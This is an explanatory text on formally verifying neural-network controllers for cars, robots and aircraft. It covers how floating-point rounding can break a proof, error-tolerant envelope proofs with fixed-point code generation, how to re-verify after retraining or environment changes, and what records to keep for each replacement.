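*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that ordinary rounding can make an image classifier violate a property that a verifier has proved. They darkened pictures until a verifier could only just prove that small changes would not affect the label, then searched within that range of changes for a picture that the real program labelled differently. They tested 32 pictures from each of two datasets with five ways of running the same network, and found such a picture in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

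Jia and Rinard looked for pictures at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so ordinary inputs would fail far less often. But a controller may routinely operate at such edges. For example, the toy car's old controller steers it closer and closer to the wall, where the envelope leaves the least room.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than the system needs gives no guarantee unless someone has bounded the error. They also ask the developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

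Five years later, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers in *No Soundness in the Real World* and still found none whose results reliably covered the running program. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network's exact function, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. They built networks that work normally in one computing environment and fail in another, and every verifier missed at least two of them. One network labelled 98 percent of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but 0.1 percent when it handled them one by one.

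Nobody is likely to train such a network by accident, but the result matters to anyone who accepts weights from an outside supplier. For other networks, the concern is small rounding differences. Szász and colleagues prove that a common method of computing bounds also covers the running program if the method uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding rules as the program. They know of no sound method for environments where the order varies.

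A system with a safety margin can use a looser bound that holds for every order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computed sum of 50 products differs from the exact sum by at most about 3 millionths of the sum of the products' absolute values, if nothing overflows or underflows. Later layers can magnify this error, so the engineer has to carry the bound through the whole network and then check that the closed loop tolerates an error of the resulting size.

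### Envelope proofs that allow for errors

VerSAILLE checks a network against a proved envelope in exact arithmetic. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend it to bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They describe control as a game. A player called Demon picks the control action and tries to keep the system safe, while Angel picks the errors and the environment's behaviour and tries to cause a crash. The method has five steps:

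1. Take an envelope that someone has already proved safe, together with its invariant.
2. State the largest possible error in the controller's inputs and in its outputs. The output error includes rounding.
3. Check that the envelope is robust. For every state inside the invariant and every sensor error, it must allow Demon some action that remains allowed in the true state after any output error.
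4. Check that the action the network actually chooses also remains allowed after any of these errors.
5. Generate code whose rounding error stays within the stated bound.

For the toy car with an output error of at most δ, the network check looks for a solution to

p > 0, −δ ≤ e ≤ δ and p + 0.1(v⁺ + e) ≤ 0,

where v⁺ is the network's output for p. The error e is just one more input to the query, so existing verifiers for exact arithmetic can handle it. If no solution exists, the original guarantee covers every program whose output stays within δ of the network's, for trips of any length.

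The robustness check shows whether any network could pass. Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a robot facing a wall. If the envelope only lets the robot stop or drive forward, the only allowed velocity at the wall is zero, and the slightest error pushes the robot into the wall. Braking earlier doesn't help, because further errors can still move it forward. If the envelope also allows reversing, the robot can choose a velocity that leaves room for the error. Without this check, an engineer whose proof failed would not know whether to retrain the network or repair the envelope.

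### A margin that absorbs rounding

In place of a network, the robot example uses the formula

v = M − 1/(0.01(p + 10)),

where a positive v moves the robot toward the wall and the controller runs at least once per unit of time. With M = 10 the formula gives exactly 0 at the wall, which is safe only if nothing ever rounds upward. With M = 9.5 it gives −0.5, so the robot backs away.

Suppose the robot is at the wall, its sensor reads 0.25 too high, and its output is also 0.25 too high. The formula gives about −0.256 for p = 0.25. The output error raises this to about −0.006, so the robot still backs away. Teuber and colleagues proved that the robot tolerates both errors at once at every distance up to 100.

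They then generated code in fixed point, a format that stores numbers as integers with an agreed position for the binary point. A 32-bit version had a rounding error of at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, less than a forty-thousandth of the permitted output error. The code generator Daisy could therefore shorten the numbers to 17 bits or fewer, and the time for each answer fell from 68 clock cycles to 30.

The toy car's old controller, v = −5p, has no such margin. If a rounding error of only 5.37 × 10⁻⁶ m/s always pushes the output toward the wall, a car that starts 1 m away passes the wall in the 20th period. The overshoot is only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, but it makes the theorem p > 0 false for that program, and a coarser number format would make it larger. The cautious controller, which aims for a point 0.1 m from the wall, tolerates errors of up to 0.5 m/s, about 93,000 times this rounding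 error.

### Results for cars and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to two cruise controllers and to the two aircraft networks that had passed VerSAILLE's earlier test:

| Network | Verification in exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration in a range | 2.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2.0 hours |
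| Aircraft, previous advisory "do not climb" | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Aircraft, previous advisory "do not descend" | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.8 hours |

All four networks passed, but the researchers had to revise the earlier cruise-control envelope. It let the car come so close to the one ahead that only braking at exactly full strength would prevent a crash, so an error in the braking command could cause one. They proved the revised envelope safe and robust.

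Three of the networks choose the action with the best score, so wherever an error could change the choice from one action to another, the proof has to show that both are safe. The aircraft networks needed 42 bits per number when every number had the same format, so the result would no longer have applied if they had been moved to ordinary 32-bit fixed-point code.

The method needs a proved envelope. Its robustness check can reject a robust envelope, because the counterexample may be a state that the system never reaches. The generated code runs on FPGAs, which are chips with configurable circuits, and the tools report its exact running time in clock cycles, which also helps with deadlines. An engineer using a graphics processor has to obtain the rounding bound another way.

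### After retraining

Retraining produces a new component. The proof about the rest of the system still holds, but the engineer has to check the new network, and there are four main ways to do so:

| Method | What it shows about the new network | Does the system's guarantee carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Full verification | It satisfies the contract | Yes |
| Verification that reuses earlier results | It satisfies the contract, if each reused result is valid for it | Yes |
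| Proof of agreement with the old network | Its outputs are close to the old ones, or it makes the same choices | Only if the old network had enough margin, or the choices are identical |
| Regression tests | It behaves as expected on the tested inputs | No |

If a system checks every answer, or has a monitor with a verified fallback, its safety proof remains valid after the network is retrained, because the proof assumes nothing about the network's outputs. The engineer still has to check that the new network meets its deadlines and doesn't trigger the fallback much more often than the old one.

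Full verification is the simplest choice when the network is small. The slowest verification with errors in the table above took less than half an hour, which is little compared with the work of proving the envelope.

### Reusing parts of an earlier proof

A verifier can reuse some facts it finds in one search to speed up a later one. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store conflicts, which are combinations of on and off units that cannot occur in any counterexample. They prove that a conflict remains valid if the new query covers a smaller region of inputs or a smaller set of forbidden outputs. In their tests, reusing conflicts made one kind of task 1.35 times as fast and another 1.92 times as fast.

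That result applies only when the network stays the same. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2p − 1) for p between 1 and 100. It is always on, so the verifier stores "this unit is off" as a conflict. If the engineer narrows the range of p to 1 through 50, the conflict is still valid. But if retraining changes the unit to max(0, 2p − 3), the unit is off at p = 1. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this case and might miss a real counterexample.

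When a network changes, the verifier has to check each stored fact again. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this for networks that have been quantised or pruned (stripped of some units or connections). It extracts from the original proof the smallest sets of conditions that contradict each other, tests whether each set is still contradictory in the compressed network, and uses those that are to shorten the search. Li and Li report high reuse rates and a significant speedup on ACAS Xu networks and on classifiers of handwritten digits. This could probably work after retraining too if the units keep the same layout, but large weight changes would leave fewer facts to reuse.

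Other tools reuse only the order in which the verifier considered its cases. This is safe even if the weights have changed a lot, because the new search still covers every case and a bad order only slows it down.

### Proving that two networks agree

Differential verification compares an old network with a new one. Suppose the old network computes −5p and the new one computes −5.01p, where p lies between 0 and 100. Bounding each network separately gives output ranges of −500 to 0 and −501 to 0, which show only that the outputs differ by at most 501. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.01p, which is at most 1.

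*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that tracks such differences layer by layer. For proofs that two networks' outputs differ by less than ε, its median speedup over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth. The method works best when the two networks have similar weights, as they do after light retraining or pruning.

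Proving that a new network stays close to the old one preserves the system's guarantee only if the old network had a margin for error. The robot tolerated output errors of up to 0.25, so if rounding adds at most 0.05, a new controller that stays within 0.2 of the verified one is also safe. Differences from successive updates add up, so the engineer should compare every new version with the one that passed the envelope check.

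When a network chooses among actions, the engineer may want to prove that the old and new networks always make the same choice. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences between the networks doesn't help with this, because the proof also depends on how far apart the actions' scores are. They therefore propose requiring agreement only where the network is sufficiently confident. Their tool, VeryDiff, proved this property for 327 percent more test problems than α,β-CROWN did. A safety guarantee still needs a separate argument for low-confidence inputs, such as a proof that either choice is safe.

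In the worst case, proving that two networks agree is as hard as verifying a single network, so differential verification is most useful when the old network is the standard and there is no separate specification.

### What regression tests can show

Regression tests run the new network on stored inputs and compare its outputs with the old network's or with known correct ones. They take little compute and catch many mistakes, such as scores in the wrong order. The most useful test inputs are probably the counterexamples from earlier failed verifications, because retraining can bring back an old fault.

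Passing these tests does not prove that the guarantee still holds. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, treat retrained models as copies of an original. They cite earlier work showing that an inexact copy may not keep the original's safety and liveness properties. Their method grades trust in a copy by how many of the original's outputs it preserves and how similar its outputs are. The grade is based on the queries that someone has compared, so it is weak evidence about the copy's behavior on other queries.

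The same limit applies when a team moves a large model to new software without retraining it. *TTrace* compares the intermediate values of a distributed run with those of a trusted reference, and uses tolerances to distinguish programming errors from rounding. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes the result as empirical evidence of equivalence, since it covers only the runs compared.

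### When the environment changes

A guarantee can also fail when the network stays the same. If the toy car's old controller runs every 0.2 s instead of every 0.1 s, it no longer satisfies the envelope, because this has the same effect as missing every second run. The engineer has to repair the proof of the envelope before checking the network again.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) automates part of this work. Its "verification-preserving model updates" take a model and the script of its safety proof, and return a changed model with a working proof script. Many of these updates first adjust the equations of motion to fit recorded data, then derive new control rules from the equations and the safety goal. This takes a lot of computing, so it is easiest to do before deployment.

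The result can be a set of models, any of which might be right. While the system runs, it takes only actions that are safe under every model in the set, and it drops a model once observations contradict it. Suppose the toy car's motor delivers either the commanded velocity or 1.5 times as much, and nobody knows which. At 1 m from the wall, the commanded speed must be below 10 m/s under the first model and below about 6.7 m/s under the second, so the car must stay below the lower limit. It drives at a commanded 4 m/s and moves 0.4 m in 0.1 s. The second model predicted 0.6 m, so the system drops it. The car is now 0.6 m from the wall, and its speed limit is 6 m/s instead of the 4 m/s that the second model would have required.

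One version of the algorithm favours actions that help rule out models. In every version, the true model must be in the set from the start, and each state must have at least one action that is safe under all remaining models. If both conditions hold and the observations are accurate, the system never drops the true model, so every action it takes is safe. If a motor changes later, this guarantee may no longer hold, because the system may already have dropped the model that now fits.

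### Learning during operation

If a network keeps learning while the system runs, its weights may change before anyone can verify them. One solution, used in Justified Speculative Control, is to let the network learn behind a monitor, which keeps the system safe as long as the model of the environment remains correct.

Alternatively, the system can run a fixed network while a separate copy learns. The copy replaces the running network only after it passes verification. For the first cruise controller in the table, verification and code generation together took about 1.7 hours, so this approach would allow at most 14 updates a day. The system also has to switch all the weights at once, between two control decisions, because a mixture of old and new weights would be an unverified network.

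### A record for each replacement

Keeping a guarantee valid requires knowing exactly what the proof covered. The example below is for a toy-car network that imitates the cautious controller and tolerates output errors of up to 0.1 m/s.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Contract | For 0 < p ≤ 2 m, the network returns v with p + 0.1(v + e) > 0 for every error e of at most 0.1 m/s in size |
| Assumptions | The car starts between 0 and 2 m from the wall; the controller runs at least every 0.1 s; the position reading is exact; commands take effect immediately |
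| Weights | A checksum of the weight file and of any code that rescales the inputs |
| Numeric format | 32-bit fixed point, with the position of the binary point, the rounding rule and the overflow bounds |
| Use of the margin | At most 0.02 m/s for rounding and 0.08 m/s for later changes to the network |
| Tools | The version and settings of each tool, with the proof files and queries |
| Trusted base | The theorem prover, network verifier, code generator, compiler, processor, sensor and motor, and the person who checked that all the proofs use the same condition |

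The trusted base can include many tools. The cruise-control results of Teuber and colleagues rely on the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which uses Mathematica for arithmetic, and on the network verifier N3V, which uses three further tools. Additional software then prepares the network for Daisy, and Daisy and a hardware compiler produce the code. An error in any of these could invalidate the result, so the record should make it possible to find every replacement that used a faulty version.

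Software can enforce part of the record. At startup, for example, the system can compare the checksum of the weights with the stored one, and use the fallback if they differ. The record should also list the events that void the guarantee and what the engineer has to do after each:

| Event | What to do before relying on the guarantee again |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the weights or the input scaling | Check the network against the contract and generate the code again |
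| The numeric format, library, compiler or processor changes | Establish the rounding bound and the response time again |
| The sensor, the motor or the time between decisions changes | Repair the system's proof, then check the network against the new contract |
| The system leaves the verified range, or the plant monitor reports a mismatch | Switch to a fallback that is valid there, and find out which assumption failed |
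| Someone finds a bug in a tool that produced the evidence | Repeat every check that used the affected version |
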